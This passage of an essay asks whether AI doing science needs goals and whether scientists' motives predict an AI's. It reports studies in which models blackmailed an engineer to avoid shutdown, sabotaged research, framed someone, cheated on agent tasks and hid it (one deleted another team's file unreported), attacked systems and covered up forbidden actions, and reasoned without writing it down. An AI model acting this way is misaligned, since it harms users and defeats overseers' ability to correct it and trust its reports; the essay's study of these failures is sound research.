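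Ngo suggested replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks to see whether the argument still worked. His list included beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. He was willing to accept the argument for taking over the galaxy. It clearly fails for chess, since chess programs have beaten grandmasters without doing harm. He thought it very likely failed for the poem, and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis too. Since the reasoning has the same form each time, he asked what made curing cancer different.

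One reply was that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. Chess is easy and isolated, so a safe program can play it. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system can probably solve it. Starting a large company is hard and involves the world at every step. Ngo thought this made sense, but still wanted to know why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty rather than at half or twice that level.

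Another reply was that chess programs are safe only because their knowledge is limited to chess. If someone told a general-purpose AI to become the best chess player, it might acquire money and computers, or get rid of its opponents. Ngo answered that a very goal-directed AI might do undesirable things when given almost any task, so we learn little about a task from such an example. He wanted to know how goal-directed the *first* AI able to do each task would be.

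Ngo compared this with evolution. Humans took over the planet without having solved the Riemann hypothesis, because human intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. He hoped that AI would have the opposite bias.

His objection succeeds against any argument that relies on difficulty alone. It is weaker against Gillen and Barnett's argument, because curing cancer requires someone to get things done in laboratories and hospitals. But their list of large research efforts also includes the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, alongside the Apollo programme. A long proof has unforeseen obstacles too, and a good prover has to keep working towards the theorem while it deals with them, but those obstacles are all mathematical. More computers would help with a proof, so even a prover could have a reason to care about the outside world, but only if it knew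 that the outside world existed.

### A scientist that only explains

If science can be done without goals, it should be possible to build a scientist that has none. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, helped pioneer the neural networks behind current AI.

The proposal treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of things a system can do. A person with locked-in syndrome can be very intelligent yet unable to act. Bengio and his colleagues think an AI needs all three to be seriously dangerous. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could only state probabilities.

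On one definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs according to the evidence is not, but it would have a slight preference if its developers made one category count double. A language model trained only to predict text isn't goal-directed either, though later training to follow instructions typically makes it goal-directed.

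Scientist AI would have two parts. The first would generate theories about what causes what and estimate each one's probability from how well it fits the data and how short its description is. Each extra bit (a 0 or 1) in the description halves the theory's starting probability. The second would answer questions by averaging the predictions of all the theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

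Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two theories about a disease, and that the second takes ten more bits to describe. It starts out 1,024 times less probable than the first. If the data are 4,096 times as likely under the second theory, it ends up four times as probable, so the theories have probabilities of 20% and 80%. If the first gives a drug a 10% chance of working and the second gives it 60%, the system's answer is

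0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5.

A real system could not list every theory, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the answer.

The system could also recommend experiments. An experiment can show which of the two theories is right only if they predict different results. The system would favour the experiments likely to reduce its uncertainty the most, and people would carry them out and add the results to the data.

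This only partly answers Yudkowsky's point that choosing an experiment means planning. The system would still search for actions with a particular kind of result, even though people would perform them. Bengio and colleagues recognise that it might recommend ways to tamper with its sources of information, and suggest excluding such actions from the experiments it can consider.

They also acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent should do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, and reporting the result. This is very close to what Yudkowsky said about Ngo's planner.

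Even an honest prediction can influence events, as when a forecast affects an election. If developers rewarded the system for being accurate over the long term, it might learn to give answers that made the world easier to predict. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues would train it on a fixed set of data and give it no memory from one question to the next. Users could also ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

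The proposal is still mostly a plan. Researchers had used the main methods only on short theories in particular fields, and Bengio and colleagues say no one has yet shown whether larger systems can use them. Their inspiration was a "platonic and idealized version of a scientist", which leaves out the ambition and rivalry of real ones. If they succeed, ambition and rivalry will look specific to human scientists, at least for the part of science that involves explaining things.

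### What the proofs of 2026 show

AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was on Ngo's list, while people are still in charge. Humans dominated the planet long before anyone could prove it so, as Ngo argued, AI doesn't have to reach these two achievements in the same order. But Yudkowsky had allowed that a hard theorem might be an exception, so the proof is only weak evidence against his view.

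The results are hard to interpret mainly because they came from general-purpose models. Ngo had imagined an AI with far more training in mathematics and science than in gaining power, whereas Claude learned from text about everything people write about, including politics, business and war. If a model like that is good at influencing people, it may have learned how from the text rather than from doing mathematics. If it doesn't try to influence people, its developers may have trained it not to. Either result would fit both views.

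The proofs don't show whether the models are shallow in Yudkowsky's sense either. The unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis might well come from wide memory and deep search. The more readable disproof of Erdős's conjecture looks less like a product of these, but we can't tell much from either proof about how the model found it. People also chose the problems, so the models didn't need aims of their own to start work on them.

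Ngo took comfort from language models having learned to reason without first having to perform tasks in complex reinforcement learning environments, and said he would be significantly less optimistic if they had needed to. Since 2021, developers have come to use a great deal of reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and to train agents, which should make Ngo's side less confident. According to Bengio and colleagues, this kind of training gives a model goals.

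In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents with bounded technical tasks had pursued aims that nobody intended. This is evidence that a narrow assignment isn't enough to keep an AI's aims narrow. But it doesn't show that technical ability caused those aims, because the agents had general training too.

A better test would be to train an AI only on formal mathematics until it was better than any mathematician, then see how quickly it learned something quite different, such as negotiation. Researchers could compare it with an AI of the same design that had learned no mathematics. The AI trained on mathematics should have a large head start if Yudkowsky is right, and a smaller one if Ngo is. Developers have little commercial reason to try this, since general-purpose models can already prove theorems.

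Even that experiment would leave out much of what scientists do, because a mathematician can work for years needing nothing from the world except time and somewhere to write. The argument that research requires goal-directedness is strongest for projects like curing cancer, where somebody has to obtain samples, run trials and change the plan when the trials fail. A proof can't test whether that kind of work requires goal-directedness.

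## Do the motives of scientists predict the motives of AI?

Even if running a large research project requires goals, we still need to know which goals an AI would have. Human motives come from a history no AI has shared. This is a strong reason not to assume an AI would have the same motives as people, but a weaker reason to ignore how people acquire their motives, because AI systems also learn.

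### What drives eminent scientists?

Anne Roe chose her 64 scientists, all men, by asking experts to name the best researchers in biology, physics, psychology and anthropology. She took each man's life history and gave him tests of ability and personality. In *The Making of a Scientist* (1953), she describes people who worked long hours for years, often without holidays, because they liked it better than anything else. Many had no firm plans until a college project let them find something out for themselves, and after that they wanted to keep doing research.

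Scientists may overstate their curiosity because it is a flattering motive, so it helps to look at what they will give up for it. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers received by young biologists who each had several. Companies that let their scientists publish offered roughly a quarter less pay. Some biologists in effect accepted lower pay to do open science, though publishing can satisfy a wish for recognition as well as curiosity.

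The wish for recognition can be very strong. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in 1957 that the history of science is full of bitter disputes over who discovered something first. As president of the Royal Society, Newton secretly wrote much of the report in which its supposedly impartial committee credited him rather than Leibniz with inventing calculus.

In *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010), Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen studied whether scientists' motives go with their results. They used a survey of more than 1,700 people with doctorates who did research for companies. The respondents rated how much they cared about intellectual challenge, salary, job security and other features of a job, and reported how many patents they had applied for. Those who cared more about intellectual challenge had applied for more patents, even among people who worked equally long hours. Caring about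 salary was also linked to more applications, but less strongly, and caring about job security was linked to fewer. The motives may not have caused the patents, however, since someone with a string of successful inventions has less reason to worry about job security.

Persistence is harder to study fairly. Catharine Cox concluded in 1926, from the lives of 300 eminent historical figures, that great persistence could make up for somewhat lower intelligence. But she relied on biographers, who knew that their subjects' persistence had succeeded.

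Some scientists are worldly, too. Gregory Feist combined many personality studies in 1998 and found that more creative scientists tended to be more ambitious, dominant and hostile than less creative ones.

An AI might share some of these motives. Curiosity may come partly from the task itself, since a learner that seeks out what it can't yet predict tends to learn more. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI gave a game-playing program a bonus for reaching situations that surprised it. The program became the first to beat the average human score at the difficult game *Montezuma's Revenge* without seeing how people play. But the researchers chose to add that bonus. The wish for recognition presumably comes from social life, though a language model could acquire a version of it from text or from training on people's approval.

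### Why do so few brilliant people seek power?

Some scientists do seek power. Angela Merkel was a researcher with a doctorate in quantum chemistry before she went into politics. But most brilliant people never try to run a country, let alone the world. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says this is partly because they expect to fail, but also because most people find world domination unappealing. Another reason may be that other people would stop anyone who tried.

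If brilliant people leave power alone because they don't want it, becoming more able to seize it wouldn't lead them to do so. An AI with similar motives would also stay harmless as it became more capable, but its training would have to give it those motives.

If scientists refrain from seeking power because they couldn't get it, an AI may likewise behave well only because it is too weak to gain power. Its good behaviour would then be little evidence of how a much more capable system would behave.

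If scientists behave well because other people would stop them from doing harm, an AI's behaviour should depend on how closely people watch it and how easily it could resist them. Thousands of copies of a model might act together faster than people could respond. But a developer can test an AI with the same temptation a thousand times and read everything it writes, which no employer can do with a scientist.

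These explanations are hard to tell apart because they predict the same behaviour when success is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people each value power at 100 and would lose 50 by trying to get it and failing. The first has no scruples, so he will try if his chance of success, *p*, is high enough that

100*p* > 50(1 − *p*),

which means any chance above one in three. The second has scruples that count for 120 against any attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Even certain success would be worth 100 − 120 = −20 to her, so she will never try. While the chance is 1%, neither does anything and nobody can tell them apart. If it rises to 50%, only the first makes an attempt.

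The best evidence about whether people want power is how they respond when they could easily have it. Many professors regard running their department as a chore. In 1952 Israel offered its presidency to Einstein, who declined, saying that he lacked the aptitude and experience for dealing with people. The post was largely ceremonial, so this is only mild evidence that he didn't want power.

Scientists are also a biased sample. Brilliant people who want power often go into politics or business, so a study of eminent scientists will miss them. And finding that few AIs want power would be less reassuring than finding that few people do. If one scientist in 10,000 would seize power given the chance, the other 9,999 can help stop them. Copies of one model share their training, so if one copy would seize power, many of the others might too.

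### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

According to the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in 2012, almost any level of intelligence is compatible in principle with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). The chess computer Deep Blue, which searched ahead and scored the positions it reached, can illustrate the idea. If its programmers had reversed the sign of every score, it would have used the same search and the same knowledge of chess to try to lose.

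In a system that learns, ability and goals may be linked. An AI that learned chess by playing to win would know much more about winning positions than about losing ones. But the thesis is only about which combinations of ability and goals are possible, not which ones training is likely to produce.

If the thesis is right, brilliance alone explains neither a scientist's curiosity nor a scientist's lack of interest in power. Something else, such as upbringing or temperament, must explain them, and scientists' motives help predict an AI's motives only if the AI has something similar. The thesis also gives no reason to expect a brilliant AI to be ambitious or kind.

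Bostrom also argued that an AI might seek power, money and survival whatever its final goal, because they are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad replies that this shows only that power would be useful, and that an agent with several goals may have good reason not to pursue something useful. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. He adds that seeking some power is very different from seeking enough to disempower humanity.

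Thorstad tried a small test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available. He asked it to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. So a language model can understand that a goal has unstated limits, which a program with a crude hand-written goal could not. But a good answer in a conversation doesn't show what a model would do if it had the means to act.

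### People as evidence about how values form

In 2022 the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that people are the best evidence we have about how learning produces values. Theorists had been trying to describe an imaginary machine that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. One difficulty was how to make it pursue real diamonds rather than readings from its own sensors. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people already care about real diamonds, and many care about dogs and each other. Something must explain how these people came to care, whereas the machine may be impossible to build.

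In one thought experiment, Earth is visited by an alien whose species has solved the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. The aliens built computers out of protein and trained them with crude rewards, such as a signal for detecting certain carbohydrates. The visitor can't remember the details, but leaves behind a few billion of the computers, which stand for human beings, for people to examine. Alignment researchers would presumably stop their other work to study them.

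Turner and Pope wanted to learn how rewards and experience produce values, so that developers could train an AI to value whatever they chose. They did not assume that AI would turn out like people, and they did not want to copy human values into it. For their purpose, the most useful finding in Roe's study is that one college project could leave a student with a lasting desire to do research.

One of several objections readers raised online was that human kindness might not survive a large difference in power. People are roughly equal in strength, which gives them a reason to get along, and they often treat much weaker creatures, such as animals, badly. Other readers replied that most parents love their children and that some people give up meat for the sake of animals. If researchers knew why some people come to care about weaker creatures and others don't, they might be able to reproduce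 the cause in AI.

Pope added that no bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamic principles that keep birds in the air also work for much larger machines. He was also hopeful because people differ so much. Ten yes-or-no answers contain enough information to pick out the best-intentioned person in about a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so he thought whatever makes people good could be strengthened a lot. However, variation among people doesn't show that the same causes would still work in a mind far outside the human range.

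Another reader thought it naive to rely on empathy, because it evolved by helping our ancestors and no such pressure acts on AI. Turner and Pope replied that evolution built the human learning process, which then forms each person's values afresh. Aeroplanes did not have to evolve to fly, so this is a good reply to the claim that only evolution could produce empathy. But evolution adjusted the rewards people learn from over a very long time, and nobody knows how much of that adjustment was necessary.

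Another objection was that human values may not be stable. People once had a mix of desires for sex and for children. Contraception let them separate the two, and many now think the result is what they valued all along. Turner replied that he wanted to understand the process that forms values, rather than enlarge a human mind and hope it turns out well.

The hardest objection to answer was that the proposal lacked a method. One reader compared it to announcing that atomic nuclei contain a lot of energy without explaining how to extract it. A supporter replied that people had tried hard to extract nuclear energy, but hardly anyone had tried to learn about AI from how human values form. This lack of earlier work is a good reason to do the research, but it also means there were few predictions to test.

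### Is AI training more like evolution or like a lifetime?

People who expect AI to have unwanted motives often argue by analogy with evolution. Evolution favoured people who had many descendants, but people use contraception. On this argument, an AI could similarly end up wanting something different from what its developers were training it to do.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that evolution is the wrong process to compare with AI training. (The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that leaves safety methods behind.) Evolution changes genes slightly in each generation, and then each brain learns nearly everything from scratch. A brain that makes two adjustments a second makes over 1.2 billion in twenty years, all within one step of evolution. Evolution also doesn't adjust a teenager's brain when the teenager starts to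 want the wrong things. AI developers repeatedly adjust the network itself and can respond to what they see it doing, which is more like how a person learns during a lifetime.

Pope also disputes the usual reading of the contraception example, in which evolution trained people for one environment and they then misbehaved in another. He sees ancient and modern people as the results of separate training runs, since someone who grows up today learns what to want in a world that already contains contraception.

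The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described another difference in a 2025 essay. Evolution could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently. A language model learns very early what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, so later training can build on those concepts. It won't necessarily do so, since a model can understand honesty without caring about it.

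Pope says in a footnote that the comparison with a human lifetime isn't especially informative, and that being more informative than the comparison with evolution is a very low bar. A child learns from hunger, pain and affection, while a model learns from text and scores. The comparison does give some reason to expect an AI's motives to depend on what its training rewarded and in which situations. But scientists had different rewards, so it gives no reason to expect an AI to have the same motives as a scientist.

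### How human-like do an AI's motives need to be?

Carlsmith wrote his essay partly in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that training will give AI a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence acting on them would create a world worthless to people. Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic, agrees that the drives may well be strange but doubts that this would make disaster inevitable.

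He calls a motive human-like if it is built out of human concepts, even if no person has ever had it. An AI that wanted only to make paper clips would have a human-like motive, as long as it meant the same thing by "paper clip" as we do. So an AI's motives can be human-like and still be nothing like a scientist's, or anyone else's.

Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to take power. Its motives then only need to be good enough to make it refuse power in the situations it actually meets. Small errors in its values would matter enormously if it were instead going to rearrange the world to suit them, because it would push every error as far as it could. Carlsmith compares the motives needed for refusal with the ability to recognise cats. An image classifier may work very differently from a human, and a carefully altered picture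 may fool it, but it can still be right about nearly every cat it is shown.

In his main example, one AI cares about honesty and another cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to exactly the same behaviour in training. Suppose that caring about honesty is enough to stop the first from lying its way to power. The second is also safe if honesty and schmonesty agree in the cases that come up, even if they disagree in some bizarre ones. People have slightly different ideas of honesty too, and we can often trust them anyway.

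The refusals Carlsmith has in mind are about actions rather than results. Someone who refuses to lie in this sense won't lie today even to avoid telling five lies tomorrow. An AI that instead tried to minimize the total number of lies might want to control everyone who could tell one.

In Carlsmith's account, whether an AI tries to seize power depends on how much it wants power, how much it dislikes the means of getting it, how much it fears failure, and how content it is with the alternatives. The two people in the earlier example differed only in how much they disliked the means. If he is right, we should pay less attention to what scientists want and more to what they refuse to do. For example, a chemist's love of recognition does little harm if she would never invent data to get it.

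Carlsmith sees two main difficulties. First, a determined AI may find a way to get power that its scruples don't cover. Second, its scruples need to be the right strength, because weak ones will give way when the stakes are high and very strong ones may make the AI too timid to be useful. He would expect both problems even if the AI's motives were fully human-like. Strange motives make things worse, because it is harder for people to predict how the AI will apply them. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AI that is smarter than people, and hopes that earlier systems will help find a better approach.

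Some researchers think that one model's values compare well with a person's. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, imagined choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average person would want after the same reflection. He thought it would be close and that he would probably pick Claude. This is his impression rather than a measurement, and he is still very worried about future systems.

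### Does training change how an AI behaves?

If an AI's motives depend mainly on training, developers should be able to change its behaviour without making it less capable. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It began with a test in which a model handles a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. One wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail" and called the matter an ethical grey area. It went ahead even though it could recognise the moral problem, as GPT-4o could in Thorstad's test.

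Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the model's training had rewarded behaviour such as blackmail, but concluded that the safety training had left a gap, because it consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and included few cases in which the model could use tools and act for itself. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to do what its original training text suggested an AI would do, most likely based on science fiction stories. As this explanation predicts, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the model inherited blackmail from stories about machines rather than from anything scientists do.

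The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of the extra training | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of those examples | about 1% |
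| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The last result is the most surprising, because in those examples the AI only gave advice and never had to resist temptation itself. The examples also totaled just 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the larger set of dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19%.

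However, training on dilemmas similar to the test did not improve the model's results in separate, broader audits. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had more varied training. A low rate of misbehavior on a test may therefore show only that the model has learned how to behave in similar situations. Training on the advice led to better audit results, so some lessons seem to carry over.

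Kutasov and colleagues mostly used older and smaller models, and they don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also don't claim that these methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating. A change in behaviour is also only indirect evidence of a change in motive. A model might learn to avoid blackmail because it has come to care about people, or because it has learned which answers earn approval.

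In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* reported that Claude had trained other models to do better on tests of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as violating people's privacy, without reducing their abilities. This fits the idea that goals and ability can vary separately, at least to some extent. But Claude was trying to improve results on those same tests, so the improvements may not carry over to other situations any better than those from the training on dilemmas did.

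Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These findings are a problem for Carlsmith's argument, which depends on good behaviour carrying over to new situations. In 2025, he was encouraged by how well it seemed to do so.

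The team also found that the model Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. If models keep getting better at this, researchers will find it harder to learn why a model did something by reading what it wrote.

### Why do some models cheat so much more than others?

If the ability to do difficult work determined an AI's motives, the leading models should behave alike. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a very large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

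Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. Some of the figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
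| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, and rates differ widely even among models from one company. Differences in training could explain this, but the figures don't prove it. A more capable model may cheat less because it can do the task properly, and the companies with the best models may also spend the most on preventing cheating. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model with different training, as Kutasov and colleagues did.

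A low rate doesn't prove an honest character either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Scientists cheat too. In 2009 Daniele Fanelli combined surveys of researchers and found that about 2% admitted to fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once. That figure covers a whole career up to the time of the survey, whereas Gray Swan's figures are for single runs. A rate of 0.8% is therefore not necessarily better, since a model that cheats that often will cheat about 8,000 times in a million runs.

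Learning to cheat during training can also lead models to misbehave in more serious ways, as happened in an Anthropic study from August 2026 that InternetUA mentions. Knowing which shortcuts such a model's training rewarded would be more useful for predicting its behaviour than knowing how good it is at science.

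## Are more intelligent agents more consistent?

When we talk about an AI's motives, we assume that it has some and that they stay much the same over time. Coherence is how well an agent's behaviour fits one stable set of goals. Humans are the most intelligent animals, but they are not especially coherent. For example, they pay for gyms they never visit and pick quarrels with friends they want to keep. If incoherence tends to come with intelligence, a very capable AI might be too inconsistent to pursue an unwanted goal for long. But a well-known argument leads to the opposite prediction, that more intelligent agents will be more coherent.

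### Paying to go round in circles

The argument is that others can exploit an agent whose preferences are inconsistent, so a capable agent will get rid of the inconsistency. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates this with someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a mushroom slice, and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and the onion for mushroom, both at no charge, and she accepts each time. She ends up with mushroom again and a penny less, and the seller can repeat the trades.

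Philosophers call this a money pump. Any fixed ranking of the three toppings would protect her. According to similar arguments about choices with uncertain results, an agent can be sure of avoiding such losses only if it behaves as though it had assigned every outcome a numerical value and always chose the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Economists call this maximising expected utility.

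The customer might try to protect herself by looking ahead. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that this defeats the simple version, but describes another that works even on people who plan. Suppose she already has an onion slice, and the seller offers to leave her alone if she pays him a penny. If she refuses, he will offer to swap the slice for pineapple, and if she refuses that, for mushroom. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the mushroom because she likes it better than onion. At the second offer she would then be choosing between pineapple and mushroom, and she would take the pineapple. So at the first offer she is choosing between paying a penny to keep the onion and ending up with pineapple, and she pays. She could have kept the onion slice for nothing by refusing every offer, but she knows she would not refuse them all.

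*There are no coherence theorems* objects that no theorem shows that every agent must either maximise expected utility or lose out. The best-known theorem only states which preferences a utility function can describe. Someone may, for instance, have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. She could lose the dollar by swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. But she can avoid this by never taking anything worse than what she has already turned down. This rule doesn't require her to act against her preferences, at least if she knows which offers are coming.

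Gustafsson thinks that avoiding money pumps by sticking to a plan has its own problems, but he is asking what rationality requires, and we want to know what an AI will do. An AI that follows the rule would keep its dollar whether or not the rule is rational. This objection to the money pump argument doesn't help the pizza customer, whose preferences are circular, but it does show that an agent can avoid exploitation without ranking everything on one scale.

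### How strong is the pressure?

The possibility of losing money does not by itself make an agent more consistent. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), whose main author is Katja Grace, an agent will probably make itself more consistent only if it can detect the inconsistency, faces a large enough risk of loss to care about, responds to that risk by wanting to become consistent, and can change its own preferences. There is some pressure towards coherence, but it may often be too weak to matter.

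People usually fail at least one of these conditions. Hardly anyone meets a seller who offers the right series of swaps, and someone who knows she will regret a third glass of wine can't simply stop wanting it. An AI may differ because its developers can test it thousands of times and retrain it when they find behaviour that wastes money. The pressure towards coherence could therefore be stronger for AI than for people, though developers would push towards whatever behaviour they find useful, which need not be perfectly coherent.

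In her later essay on AI risk, Grace points out that no physical agent can maximise expected utility exactly, because the calculations are too large. She calls agents that push towards a goal without fully maximising anything "pseudo-agents", and thinks they vary widely in how far they go. An ordinary thermostat does very little to keep a room at 68 degrees. A better one might also open and close the windows. The most extreme system would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to control the room's temperature. People fall somewhere between the ordinary thermostat and this extreme system.

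Grace also describes weak pseudo-agents, which have even less in common with a maximiser than people do. One might consist of a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a new way to do it, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent. There may be plenty of demand for such systems, since employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways. However, this design seems to suit housework better than research, because researchers keep running into the unforeseen obstacles that Gillen and Barnett described.

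An agent that tries to become more consistent may fail. In Grace's example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace calls the new preferences exactly as incoherent as the old ones. Suppose the agent pays a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers, and swaps things it values equally for free. The change reduces its loss per cycle from three pennies to two, but it can still keep losing money forever. Grace guesses that most such changes would work better, but doesn't know.

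*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* also accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but adds that people may be unable to detect a powerful AI's remaining inconsistencies. Similarly, a chess beginner can't exploit the mistakes a grandmaster makes.

Human inconsistency probably has several causes, and they support different predictions about AI. One is that people don't have time to check every decision against every other, which is true of any machine as well. Another is that evolution gave people conflicting drives, such as hunger and the wish to be thin, which an AI need not have. A language model may also be inconsistent because it learned from millions of writers who disagreed with one another. So we have reason to expect some inconsistency in AI, but we can't work out how much from the human case alone.

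### Sixty entities, ranked twice

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tried to use data to address some of this argument. He proposed that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent. If so, the usual fear that a superintelligence will single-mindedly pursue some wrong goal is less likely to come true.

He tested the idea with a survey of 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked on both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities in total, with one person each covering AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He told none of them his hypothesis. The coherence question had several wordings, which asked how well a single fixed utility function could explain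 the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and to what degree the entity was *not* "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

The more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. This was true within each category of living creatures, institutions and AI models. At the same level of judged intelligence, AI models were ranked as far less coherent than living things. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this difference, because it preserves extra intelligence only in creatures that use it.

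The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often ranked coherence very differently. The averages still showed a clear trend, but Sohl-Dickstein thinks the disagreement should make us suspicious about what the question measured. He calls the survey a pilot, and it can't support strong conclusions because it records only what a few people with similar backgrounds believed about ants, companies and chatbots. Nobody observed how any of these behave.

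### What were the raters judging?

Critics of the survey think its question conflated at least two ideas. One is whether an entity has a simple aim that is easy to describe, as a thermostat or a company with ten employees does. The other is whether an entity works against itself, like someone who makes and abandons the same New Year's resolution every year. Google has many more aims now than when it was tiny, so it is harder to describe, but its projects don't necessarily work against each other. If raters were mostly thinking of simple aims, the survey may show only that intelligent entities can pursue more things.

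Clever behaviour can also look inconsistent to an observer who doesn't understand it. Sohl-Dickstein raises this possibility himself. A crow may be just as coherent as a sea anemone, but people can explain less of its behaviour. Commentators made this kind of error when they thought AlphaGo's move 37 might be a mistake.

Choosing well-known institutions could have created a trend by itself. Organisations may become famous for being clever or for being single-minded, while those that are neither stay obscure. Among the famous ones, the less clever would then tend to be more single-minded, even if the two qualities are unrelated in organisations generally. This explanation works less well for animals, which don't have to be impressive to be included.

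The most important problem is that, even if the trend is real, a much less coherent agent can still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein points out that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8. One with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently has an effectiveness of 30, nearly four times as much.

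Critics argued that an AI would not have to be more coherent than people to be dangerous, as long as it was capable enough. People have far more confused aims than amoebas do, but they kill millions of them by pouring bleach down a drain. The US Congress was among the least coherent institutions in the survey, but it still makes laws that everyone else has to obey.

Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledges that the trend might reverse. Very intelligent agents could notice their own inconsistencies and correct them, as people perhaps do when they set up an organisation with a mission. He suggests that if AI models start to grow more coherent as they become more intelligent, we should worry more about the single-minded kind of failure.

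### Measuring inconsistency in AI's mistakes

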